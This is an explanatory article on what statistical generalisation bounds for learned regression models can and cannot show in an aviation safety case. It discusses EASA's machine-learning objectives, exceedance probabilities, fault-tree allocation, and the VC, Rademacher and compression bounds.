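# Generalisation guarantees for learned regression models and what they can support in a safety claim

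## What a guarantee about a regression model's error says

A regression model is a function that predicts a quantity on a continuous scale, such as a temperature, a braking distance or an aircraft's distance from the middle of a runway. Engineers often obtain such functions by machine learning, in which a program adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a collection of examples with known answers. Statistical learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies this procedure, provides generalisation guarantees, which are mathematical limits on how far the model's average error on new cases can exceed its average error on the cases the developers had. A safety engineer instead needs to know how often an error will be large enough to cause harm. The two are easy to confuse because both are stated as a small number described using the word "probability".

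Europe's civil aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explicitly asks for such guarantees. One objective in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) is that "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". This is early guidance and not yet law. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026, and in September it had still not responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

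Suppose an aircraft has a forward-looking camera and a learned model that estimates the aircraft's lateral offset from the centreline from each picture of the runway. The offset is in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. An estimate counts as a failure if it is wrong by more than 5 m. This threshold is the error limit, written τ (tau), and the probability that a single prediction's error exceeds it is the exceedance probability. The 5 m figure was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and does not come from a regulation.

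Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe an existing system much like this one, an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera on its wing to taxi without a pilot's input. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters uses each 360-by-200-pixel colour image to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller steers using those two estimates. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) covers only the network's estimate of the distance from the centreline.

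### Expected error and measured error

For a picture $x$ with true offset $y$, the model's estimate is $f(x)$ and its error is $e = f(x) - y$. A loss function turns the error into a non-negative penalty, so errors to the left and right cannot cancel. The usual choices are the squared error $e^2$, whose average is the mean squared error, and the absolute error $|e|$, whose average is the mean absolute error.

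The expected error, or risk, is the average loss over the whole distribution $P$ from which pictures and true offsets come:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has all the pictures the camera will ever take. What the developers have is a data set $D$ of $n$ examples, on which they can compute the measured error:

$$\hat{R}_D(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$$

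EASA calls these the out-of-sample error and the in-sample error.

Expected error depends on both the model and the data distribution. Asaadi and colleagues used a flight simulator that let them set the weather to clear or overcast and the time to anything from 07:30 to 14:00. The same trained network can have quite different expected errors on clear mornings and overcast afternoons, so a statement of expected error is incomplete without the conditions.

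Developers normally split their examples into three sets. The learning algorithm fits the parameters to the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices that the algorithm does not, such as the number of layers or which of several trained candidates to keep. They then measure the chosen model on the test set. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the other two. The agency also warns that developers who rework the model after a disappointing test result may no longer be able to rely on that test set, and may need to collect a new one.

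Test data are kept separate from training data because a flexible model can memorise. A model could store every training picture with its true offset and return 0 m for any other picture. Its training error would be zero, but its expected error would be as large as that of a model that always returns 0 m. The difference between expected error and measured error is the generalisation gap, $|R(f) - \hat{R}_D(f)|$. For this model, the gap would be large if $D$ were the training set but small if $D$ were a test set, where the measured error would also be large.

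It therefore matters which data the error was measured on, and sources differ. EASA's formula uses the training error. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, allows the training, validation or test error. The gap indicates how far an engineer can trust the measured error, but that error must also be low, because a poor model can have a small gap too. For example, a model that predicts 0 m for every input has almost no gap on any reasonably large data set, because it is equally poor everywhere.

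### The bound and its probabilities

A generalisation bound limits the gap. In its generic form it reads:

$$\Pr_{D}\left(\,|R(f)-\hat{R}_D(f)| \le \varepsilon\,\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

ε is the largest gap the bound allows between measured and expected error, in the same units as the loss, and the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose the runway model has a measured error of 0.8 m² and a bound gives ε = 0.2 m² with δ = 0.0001. The developers can then state, with 99.99% confidence, that the expected squared error is at most 1 m². How small ε can be depends on the amount of data and, for many bounds, on the complexity of the model family the algorithm chose from.

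Three different things in this setting have an average or a probability attached, and most misreadings come from swapping them.

The probability outside the brackets, which δ limits, is taken over possible data sets. If 10,000 teams each collected their own $n$ examples in the same way and trained their own model, then with δ = 0.0001 at most about one team would have a gap larger than ε. A real project has one data set, for which the bound either holds or fails, and nobody can tell which. δ is therefore not the model's failure rate, and δ = 0.0001 does not mean that one prediction or one landing in 10,000 goes wrong.

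The expected error inside the brackets is an average over pictures. EASA describes such results as bounds "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". "Almost all" refers to the confidence level set by δ, and "on average" means that even when the bound holds, it limits only the average error over inputs.

The exceedance probability is taken over the random draw of one new picture, with the model held fixed. Of the probabilities involved, it is the closest to a safety engineer's concern, but it appears in the formula above only if the developers choose a loss that includes it.

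The standard bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution $P$, and that the new pictures also come from $P$. Camera data can easily violate independence. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so 10,000 frames from ten landings carry information closer to that of ten examples than of 10,000, and a bound computed with $n$ = 10,000 will be far too optimistic. The assumption of a single distribution is harder to meet, or even to state. EASA's formula has the data sets drawn from the "input space", but a space of possible images has no probabilities until someone specifies how often each kind of image occurs. Fog, low sun and worn paint all belong to the space, and $P$ determines how much each counts towards the average. For a safety claim, $P$ should be the distribution the aircraft will meet in service.

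### Two models with the same average error

How often does the runway model's estimate miss by 5 m or more if the data are independent, the distribution is right, the bound holds, and the expected squared error is exactly 1 m²?

One model that fits the description has Gaussian errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. An error of 5 m is then five standard deviations from the mean, so the model exceeds the limit about 6 times in 10 million predictions.

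Another model is exactly right on 96% of pictures. On the other 4% its estimate is 5 m off, perhaps because it mistakes some other painted line for the centreline. Its mean squared error is 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 25 = 1 m², the same as the Gaussian model's, yet it reaches the 5 m limit some 70,000 times as often. (Errors of exactly 5 m are on the limit rather than beyond it, but errors of 5.01 m on 3.98% of pictures also give a mean squared error of about 1 m².) The mean absolute error is even more misleading here. It is about 0.8 m for the Gaussian model and 0.2 m for the other, so it ranks the dangerous model first.

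Markov's inequality, an elementary result of probability theory, shows how bad things can get. Take any quantity $Z$ that is never negative and any positive number $a$. Each time $Z$ reaches $a$, it contributes at least $a$ to the average, so the average of $Z$ must be at least $a$ times the probability that $Z$ reaches $a$. Dividing by $a$ gives

$$\Pr(Z \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{a}$$

For the runway model, let $Z$ be the squared error and $a$ = 5² = 25 m²:

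$$\Pr(|e| \ge 5\text{ m}) \le \frac{1\text{ m}^2}{25\text{ m}^2} = 4\%$$

The lapsing model reaches this ceiling exactly, so no inequality that uses only the mean squared error can guarantee an exceedance probability below 4%. Better data do not solve this problem. To guarantee the Gaussian model's actual exceedance probability this way, the developers would need an expected squared error of about 0.000014 m², which corresponds to a typical error of under 4 mm.

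The lapsing model is contrived, and real errors may look roughly Gaussian, but a safety claim that relies on this depends on the shape of the error distribution far from its centre, where there are hardly any data. In a test on 10,000 independent pictures, the Gaussian model would produce 0.006 errors beyond 5 m on average, so almost certainly none. A model that lapses on one picture in 20,000 would also, more likely than not, produce none, even though it fails nearly 90 times as often. Penalising large errors more heavily helps a little. The Gaussian model's average fourth power of the error is 3 m⁴, from which Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.48% on the probability of an error beyond 5 m, still more than 8,000 times the true figure.

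A more promising repair is to change what the developers average. Let the loss be 1 when the absolute error is greater than τ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the exceedance probability itself, and Markov's inequality is no longer needed. EASA points this way when it suggests defining the in-sample error with a metric "commensurate with the safety hazard", though it adds that such errors remain "quantities on average". Dalla Corte carries the idea out for regression. He calls the share of examples with an error above τ the exceedance rate, and his bound, in which $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the model's true failure probability, implies

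$$p_{\text{fail}} \le \text{exceedance rate} + \varepsilon$$

with confidence 1 − δ, where he sets δ at 0.0001. On 10,000 test pictures this measure would separate the two runway models at once, with about 400 failures against none.

This is a real gain, but what the developers can claim now depends on ε. If ε is 0.01, the guarantee for a model with no recorded failures is only that its failure probability is at most 1%. Dalla Corte also lists the conditions for treating the exceedance rate as a failure probability: the data must be complete and representative, the true values must be accurate, the relation between inputs and outputs must stay the same over time, and an error above τ must actually amount to a failure. The rate can still hide conditions in which the model fails much more often. In an illustration with invented figures, he sorts 7,284 validation examples by light and visibility.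 The rate is 0.3% by day in clear air and 4.8% at night with visibility under 1 km. The pooled rate is 0.8%, which greatly understates the risk of landing in those night conditions.

### Four differences between a bound and a safety requirement

A safety requirement sets the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event, and this limit is lower for more severe harms. A generalisation bound differs from such a requirement in four ways.

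- A bound on the usual losses limits an average, while harm comes from large errors. Without further evidence about those errors, an average of 1 m² is compatible with a 5 m miss on one picture in 25.
- The bound concerns one prediction picked at random, but aviation requirements count events per flight hour or per operation. At ten predictions a second, a two-minute operation contains 1,200 of them, so even the Gaussian model could break the limit in as many as 7 operations out of 10,000.
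- Development data fix the distribution to which the bound applies, whereas the requirement applies to the conditions the aircraft actually meets. Nothing in the formula measures how far apart the two are.
- The requirement covers the whole system, of which the model is one part. Asaadi and colleagues ask that the aircraft's true offset stay below 2 m throughout a taxi, and that depends on the controller and the aircraft's inertia as well as on the network's estimates.

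## How safety requirements become error limits for a learned model

Aviation engineers turn a requirement on a whole aircraft into a limit on one model's errors in several steps, most of which they had settled long before machine learning.

### Hazards, severity and permitted probability

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and they grade the worst effect they find credible. They call the graded outcome a failure condition; other industries call it a hazard. The grade determines the quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of that failure condition, and the development assurance level, which is how rigorously the developers must work.

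| Severity | Worst credible effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

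The figure for minor conditions comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on small aeroplanes, and the other three are for airliners. The US guidance is much more lenient for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, allowing a catastrophic failure condition a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The severity of a failure depends on what other safeguards could prevent an accident. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, an example adapted from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev, Rhein, Beller and colleagues. The system can warn the crew or apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the warning. Pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning removes an extra layer of protection, and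 the hazard assessment classifies it as minor. The same failure would presumably be classified as more severe if the network had sole control of the brakes.

A fault tree then divides the objective among the components. Engineers put the failure condition at the top and the events that could cause it below, joined by OR gates where any one event is enough and AND gates where several must happen together. For rare, independent events, the probabilities approximately add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate. In Pai's tree, the warning can go wrong because the cockpit display malfunctions, because other hardware fails, or because the braking controller malfunctions, which includes the network failing to detect the sign. Any one of these is enough, so their combined probability must stay within the objective.

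The top-level budget is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The original assessment allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Over an average flight of four hours, that is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the total. The assessment also assumed that an aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight, which halves the per-flight figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai describes the result as a limit per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a limit per sign.

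Pai also corrects a mistake in the earlier fault tree that is easy to make with learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning as loss of the warning function. But a warning can also be missing because the network's output is wrong, even when all the equipment is powered, connected and working as built. Traditional fault trees have no entry for that event.

### Can a deterministic program have a failure probability?

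Aviation does not give conventional software a failure probability. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper that safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure. A processor can fail at any time through age or heat, and its manufacturer can estimate how often. A program gives the same output whenever it starts from the same state and gets the same input, so if that output is wrong, it has been wrong since someone wrote the code.

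Regulators therefore concentrate on how developers look for errors. At higher assurance levels, developers must trace code to requirements more thoroughly, review and test more, and keep the people who check the work more independent of the people who write it. The level measures this effort and does not convert into a failure rate. Pai notes that the software guidelines deliberately avoid the idea of a failure probability.

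A trained network that no longer learns in use is just as deterministic as other software. Pai's case for giving it a failure probability anyway is that the inputs arrive at random even though the model's response to each is fixed. Let $\Pr_X(x)$ be the probability that the next input is $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ be 1 if the model's response to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

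The failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. For a regression model, "wrong" can mean an absolute error above a threshold τ, in which case the failure probability is the exceedance probability.

This mathematics is sound, but it applies equally well to an ordinary program with a bug, and some researchers do estimate software reliability this way. A better reason to treat learned models differently is that their developers expect errors to remain at release. When programmers find an error in conventional code, they can usually trace it to particular lines and correct it, and the whole process aims to leave none. The developers of a sign detector may know that it misses 10% of images and release it anyway because the rest of the system can cope. Safety engineers cannot express that 10% miss rate as an assurance level.

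One serious objection is that a deterministic model repeats its mistakes, whereas random hardware faults spread across a fleet. An average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ could mean that each sign has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being missed on each encounter, or that one sign in 5,000, perhaps a faded one at a particular airport, is missed by every aircraft that passes it. In the second case, the low average does not protect crews at that airport.

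Failure probabilities are also harder to combine for learned models. Two processors usually fail independently, so engineers can multiply their failure probabilities at an AND gate. But two copies of one network fail on the same images, and two networks trained on similar data may share many of their failures. EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated. It also concedes in a footnote that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

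Pai partly answers this by limiting how he uses the failure probability. He uses the fault tree to specify what the model must achieve, and separate tests must show that it does. He also accepts that the probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable. Within those limits, a failure probability is a reasonable design target for a learned model. Its accuracy as a prediction for a particular aircraft on a particular route depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the inputs the model receives there.

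### The objectives in EASA's Issue 02

EASA keeps the assurance levels and adds numbers alongside them. It will initially accept a learned component only if it contains no items at assurance level A or B. This broadly keeps machine learning out of functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience accumulates.

Four of the paper's objectives connect a model's errors to the safety assessment.

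- SA-01 asks for a safety assessment that addresses whatever is specific to machine learning. The applicant chooses performance metrics, lists the ways in which the learned component can fail, and uses the metrics to estimate conservatively how probable each failure is, where the assessment needs numbers.
- LM-04 is the request for quantifiable generalisation bounds.
- LM-09 asks the applicant to measure the trained model's performance on the test set and feed the result back into the safety assessment.
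- LM-14 asks the applicant to verify the bounds from LM-04 using the test set.

The margin between the measured and expected error rates links SA-01 to LM-04. Suppose the fault tree for the runway model allows errors above 5 m on at most 1% of estimates, and the developers can prove that the expected exceedance rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above the measured one. The measured rate must then be 0.8% or less. If the best bound they could prove were 1.5 points, even a measured rate of zero would not be low enough. For this situation, EASA suggests either constraining the learning process so that a tighter bound applies or changing the system so that it tolerates more errors.

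LM-09 also requires applicants to explain any difference between the metrics they use on the test set and those they used for LM-04. Without this requirement, a developer could prove a bound on the mean squared error, report a low exceedance rate on the test set, and leave the impression that the bound covers the exceedance rate. A bound on the mean squared error limits the exceedance rate only through something like Markov's inequality, with the drawback described earlier.

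How much LM-14 adds depends on where the bound came from. If the developers derived it from the training data, the test set is a real check. Suppose the exceedance rate was 0.6% in training and the bound on the gap was 0.2 percentage points. A rate of 1.5% on a large test set would suggest that the examples were not independent or that the two sets came from different conditions, although an extraordinarily unlucky draw of training data could also explain it. A test rate of 0.7% would support the bound but not prove it. However, EASA also lets applicants obtain the bound for LM-04 from test data, because bounds based on model complexity are often too loose for large neural networks. If they do, checking the bound on the same test set adds almost no information.

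After the margin step in EASA's example procedure, the applicant works out how later processing, such as a filter that discards implausible estimates, changes the failure probabilities. The applicant also examines the cases with unusually large errors, checks whether they cluster under particular operating conditions, and proposes limitations or design changes to address them. The final safety requirements come only after these steps. The model's error limit and the design of the surrounding system therefore have to be settled together, usually over several rounds.

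### What changed in 2025 and 2026

EASA has since published two more texts, neither of them final. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 appeared on 10 November 2025, and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. Both dates come from EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

The notice begins the rulemaking itself. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wants to begin with the areas of aviation that the Act names and extend the framework to others later. The consultation ran for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the framework to each area. The effects could be wide, because the terms of reference for the task list all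 related certification specifications among the texts EASA may amend.

Like Issue 02, proposed Issue 03 is guidance. It extends the concept paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026. Its consultation page has the proposed text but no final version, so Issue 02 is the latest completed issue.

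For generalisation bounds, the important change is a split. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, maps the old objectives to the proposed ones:

| Issue 02 | Subject | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Generalisation bounds | S-LM-06 (a priori) and SU-LM-14 (a posteriori) |
| LM-09 | Performance on the test set | SU-LM-10 |
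| LM-14 | Verification of the bounds | SU-LM-14 |

Developers can state an a priori bound before they have a trained model, from such things as the amount of data and the complexity of the model family. An a posteriori bound uses evidence about the trained model. An applicant could use either kind of bound to address LM-04 under Issue 02.

The split makes the overlap between LM-04 and LM-14 easier to see, but it may also make compliance harder for anyone using a large neural network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the a priori objective for such networks, and it offers its own method, checking every permitted input, only for the a posteriori objective. If EASA adopts the split and insists on both halves, a good result on the finished model will no longer be enough. The effect depends largely on what EASA will accept as a means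 of meeting S-LM-06, and the final text may differ from the proposal.

### A detector that may miss one image in eight

No EASA text prescribes how to derive an error limit for the model from an objective such as 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai provides a method, which the braking system illustrates.

At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 15.4 m every second. It covers 46 m during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The maximum distance at which the system has to detect a sign is 85 m, which leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for the system to reach a decision. At ten images a second, this would be 12 images, the number Pai uses.

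The network judges each image separately, and a simple rule then counts the results. If at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order, the system confirms the sign. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If each image has the same miss probability $p$, and misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives

$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

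Setting this equal to the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and solving for $p$ gives about 0.124. The network can miss the sign in about one image in eight, and the system will still fail to confirm only one sign in 5,000. The vote makes this possible because seven misses out of twelve are very unlikely when each has a probability of about an eighth.

Whether the system meets its safety objective depends on the confirmation rule as well as the network. By the same formula, requiring only 5 detections would raise the tolerable miss rate to about 17%, and requiring 7 would lower it to about 8%. Dmitriev and colleagues had required 5 detections and accepted a miss rate of up to 19%. Under Pai's formula, that combination fails on about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

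Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms easier to confirm. Pai leaves false alarms out of his calculation and says that this makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be.

Pai then adds a margin of the kind EASA describes. The expected miss rate must be at most 0.124, but the rate measured in testing must be at most 0.1. A network whose true rate was 0.1 would leave about 5 signs in 100,000 unconfirmed, a quarter of what the objective allows. He sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between the two limits, and this determines how many test images he needs.

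The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Pai concedes that successive video images are correlated and also requires the finished system to meet the original objective on realistic sequences.

His model is a classifier, and he leaves regression to future work, but the extension is fairly direct. If an error above τ counts as a miss, everything up to the vote applies unchanged.

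For numerical estimates, a median can replace the vote. Suppose the runway system uses the median of its last 13 offset estimates, and the aircraft's true offset hardly changes in that time. The median can be wrong by more than τ only if at least 7 of the 13 estimates are. If each estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong by more than τ and the errors are independent, the median will be wrong by that much at most about once in 10,000 times. An average of the 13 would be less safe, since one very large error could push it past the limit.

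### Choosing τ

The result of converting errors to hits and misses depends heavily on the threshold τ. A classifier comes with its own definition of a mistake, but nothing in a regression model determines that an error of 5 m is too large and one of 4.9 m is acceptable. If developers choose τ after seeing the model's errors, they can make almost any model pass.

One sound approach is to work back from the harm to an error limit. Asaadi and colleagues required their taxiing aircraft to stay within 2 m of the centreline. If simulation showed that the controller and the aircraft's inertia could take it 1.2 m off the centreline even with perfect estimates, the estimates could be wrong by at most 0.8 m, assuming the two contributions add. Another approach is to take the limit from an existing accuracy standard for the equipment that the model replaces or assists, if there is a suitable one. This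 fits EASA's general principle that a system with machine learning should carry no more risk than an equivalent traditional one.

Both approaches still require judgement. An error of 0.8 m may be harmless if it lasts a tenth of a second but dangerous if it lasts five seconds, and the danger may also depend on speed, with the same error harmless at walking pace and dangerous at 30 knots. A single error limit τ has to cover all these cases, so a cautious developer sets it for the worst one and accepts that many recorded "failures" would have had no effect.

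### Fixed limits for regression models

Dalla Corte's thesis deals specifically with regression and sets its error limits differently. His global requirement caps the exceedance rate at 10% minus ε for minor failure conditions and 5% minus ε for major ones. These are also the two classes that EASA's restriction on assurance levels broadly allows. If ε is 1 percentage point, a model whose failure would be major may have at most 4% of its measured errors above τ. He adds a requirement for subgroups of the data and another that he calls operational tolerance. He applies the process to a helicopter system that helps the pilot align with a runway.

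Subtracting ε builds the same margin that EASA asks for into the requirement from the start. This is convenient because a team knows what it has to measure before it trains anything, but a team with little data has to meet a stricter limit.

These percentages, however, permit exceedances far more often than the hourly objectives permit failures. A model that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour. For a minor failure condition, 10% of these predictions, or 3,600 an hour, may exceed the error limit, while the objective is one event in 1,000 hours. For a major condition, 5%, or 1,800 an hour, may exceed it, while the objective is one event in 100,000 hours. The objective for a major condition is a hundred times stricter than for a minor one, but the permitted exceedance rate is only halved.

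Other safeguards have to make up the difference. Dalla Corte describes design assurance as evidence that the developers followed specific guidelines and verification procedures, or that the product includes safety elements such as redundancy and runtime monitors. A runtime monitor checks inputs or outputs during use and can reject them. He leaves the step to a probability of failure per flight hour to future developments, and lists the safety objectives attached to assurance levels among the open challenges.

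Pai's calculation suggests that a 10% limit is less unreasonable than it looks. His detector can miss 12.4% of images and still meet an objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ because the system uses a simple counting rule. But Pai derived the 12.4% from that objective and that rule, and a different system would have a different limit. A fixed 10% limit is not derived from the system it is applied to, so it might be needlessly strict for a model whose output passes through a long filter and far too lenient for one whose output goes straight to the controls.

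The pattern of the errors also matters. If isolated errors affect 10% of predictions, a vote or median over a second or two of data can easily filter them out. A model that is reliable on nine approaches and wrong throughout the tenth has the same exceedance rate, but this filtering will not help it. The fixed limits are therefore best understood as a minimum standard for screening out poor models, and they cannot replace the hourly objective.

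### A requirement already written as a statistic

Section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a US medical device rule, states its accuracy requirements directly as error limits, percentages and confidence levels. It covers integrated continuous glucose monitors, which estimate a person's blood glucose from a sensor under the skin and can pass the estimate to other devices, including automated insulin pumps. Converting the sensor signal to a glucose value is a regression task, whether or not the manufacturer used machine learning to build the conversion.

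In a clinical study, the manufacturer compares the monitor's readings with laboratory-grade blood measurements. The share of readings within each error limit must exceed these figures:

| Monitor's reading | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL (limits in mg/dL) | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (limits in percent) | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL (limits in percent) | 80% | 99% |

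Over the whole measuring range, the share within 20% must also exceed 87%.

The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the measured share has to exceed the required figure, which corresponds to δ = 0.05. With 1,000 independent readings below 70 mg/dL, about 87% would have to fall within 15 mg/dL to satisfy the 85% requirement. With only 100 readings, the manufacturer would need about 91%. The margin between the measured share and the lower end of the interval serves as ε, so less data again means a stricter limit on the measured result.

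Several features of the rule would transfer well to aviation. It uses two error limits, so a model with rare but enormous errors cannot pass just because most of its errors are small. It sets separate requirements for low, normal and high readings, so good performance in the middle of the range cannot make up for poor performance at the ends. It also groups the results by the value the monitor displays, because the patient or the pump must act on that value without access to the true one.

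The rule also prohibits the most dangerous errors. When the monitor reads above 180 mg/dL, no corresponding blood measurement in the study may be below 70 mg/dL, and when it reads below 70 mg/dL, none may be above 180 mg/dL. The first error could lead to an insulin dose for someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

The glucose rule sets no limit on how often wrong readings may injure someone. A monitor that gives a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so even if only 1% of them were more than 40% off, that would be about three a day. Manufacturers can carry out the rule's test as written, whereas aviation rules start with a permitted rate of harmful events, which is hard to translate into model errors.

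## Bounds computed from training data and model complexity

EASA's objective LM-04 is to provide a limit on the gap between measured and expected error. The oldest method for deriving this limit requires only the training data and a measure of how many different models the learning algorithm could have produced.

### Why training error is too low

A learning algorithm chooses parameters that make the training error small, so the training error is on average lower than the error on new data. *'Basic' Generalization Error Bounds for Least Squares Regression with Well-specified Models* (2021) gives the exact difference for least squares when the data follow a linear formula with $m$ unknown coefficients, plus random noise of variance σ². After a fit to $n$ examples, the expected mean squared error is σ²(1 − m/n) on the training data and σ²(1 + m/n) on fresh measurements at the same inputs.

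With noise of 1 m, 100 examples and 20 coefficients, the training error is 0.8 m² and the error on fresh measurements is 1.2 m². The model fits part of the noise, which lowers the training error and raises the error on fresh measurements by the same amount. With 100 coefficients, the training error would be zero and the error on fresh measurements would be 2 m².

### Uniform convergence and the VC bound

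Neural networks have no such exact formula, so theorists look for an upper bound on the bias. They start with a single model fixed before any data is collected. If its loss always lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the error measured on $n$ independent examples differs from the expected error by more than ε with probability at most $δ = 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.0001, ε is 0.022.

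That result does not cover a trained model. The algorithm picks the model after seeing the data, and it may pick one that only looks good because of quirks in this sample. Uniform convergence repairs this by requiring the gap to be small for every model in the family at once, so that it no longer matters which one the algorithm picks. If the family has $M$ models, the chance that the sample misleads about at least one of them is at most $M$ times the chance for one, which gives

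$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Choosing among a million models raises ε only from 0.022 to 0.034, because ε depends on the logarithm of $M$. But a network with two million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a family of $2^{64{,}000{,}000}$ models, for which the formula gives ε ≈ 47. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what was known without data.

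Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) found a better way to count. Two parameter settings that are right and wrong on exactly the same examples can count as one. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of examples on which the family can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong. Beyond that number, the count of patterns grows far more slowly than the count of all conceivable ones. EASA prints the resulting bound on the generalisation gap $G$ as

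$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

(EASA writes "log" without a base, which usually means the natural logarithm.) Each example must count as either right or wrong, so for a regression model this bounds the exceedance rate, not the mean squared error.

With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a large network, and ten million training examples, 2n/d is 20, its logarithm is about 3.0, and the bound on the gap between training and true error is √0.30 ≈ 0.55. A runway model that exceeded its error limit on 0.5% of the training pictures would be guaranteed to exceed it on at most about 55% of new pictures. A common textbook version with larger constants gives a gap of 0.63. The confidence parameter hardly matters, since ln(1/δ) is about 9 for δ = 0.0001 and the other term is about three million.

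Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 1.2 × 10¹¹ examples. A camera recording ten pictures a second would need almost 400 years to collect them, and the pictures would not be independent. EASA concludes that the values for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", but leaves open the possibility that applicants could use sharper bounds later. The formula already gives useful bounds for small models. For example, with a VC dimension of 20 and a million examples, the gap is at most about 0.015.

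### Rademacher complexity and weight norms

The VC dimension describes the worst possible set of examples. Rademacher complexity uses the examples the developers actually have. Flip a coin for each training example and mark it +1 or −1. Then search the family for the model whose losses best match the marks, with large losses on the plus examples and small ones on the minus examples, and record the average of mark times loss. The average of this result over many rounds of coin flips is the complexity. Since the marks are pure noise, it measures how well the family can fit noise. For losses between 0 and 1, with confidence 1 − δ,

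$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + 2\times\text{complexity} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A family that can fit any pattern has a complexity of about one half. Twice that is 1, so the bound is vacuous again. This case is realistic, because Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit labels assigned at random.

Norm-based bounds restrict the family to networks with small weights. They typically multiply together a measure of the size of each layer's weights, and in a deep network the product can be extremely large. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed one such bound for two ordinary image classifiers and got limits on the error rate of about 3 × 10⁸ per cent and 4 × 10²¹ per cent. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026)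 instead measures how far training has moved the weights from their starting values. This distance can be much smaller than the size of the weights, but the paper's results are for shallow networks.

Norm-based measures can be misleading as well as loose. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, warns that some of them correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used one of these to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that generalises worse.

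### Compression bounds

A network may be simple despite having many parameters. If a code fixed in advance can encode it in $b$ bits, it belongs to a family of at most $2^b$ models, and the formula for finite families applies with $\ln M = b \ln 2$. A network that compresses to 1,000 bits needs about 3.5 million examples for a gap of 0.01. The guarantee covers the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

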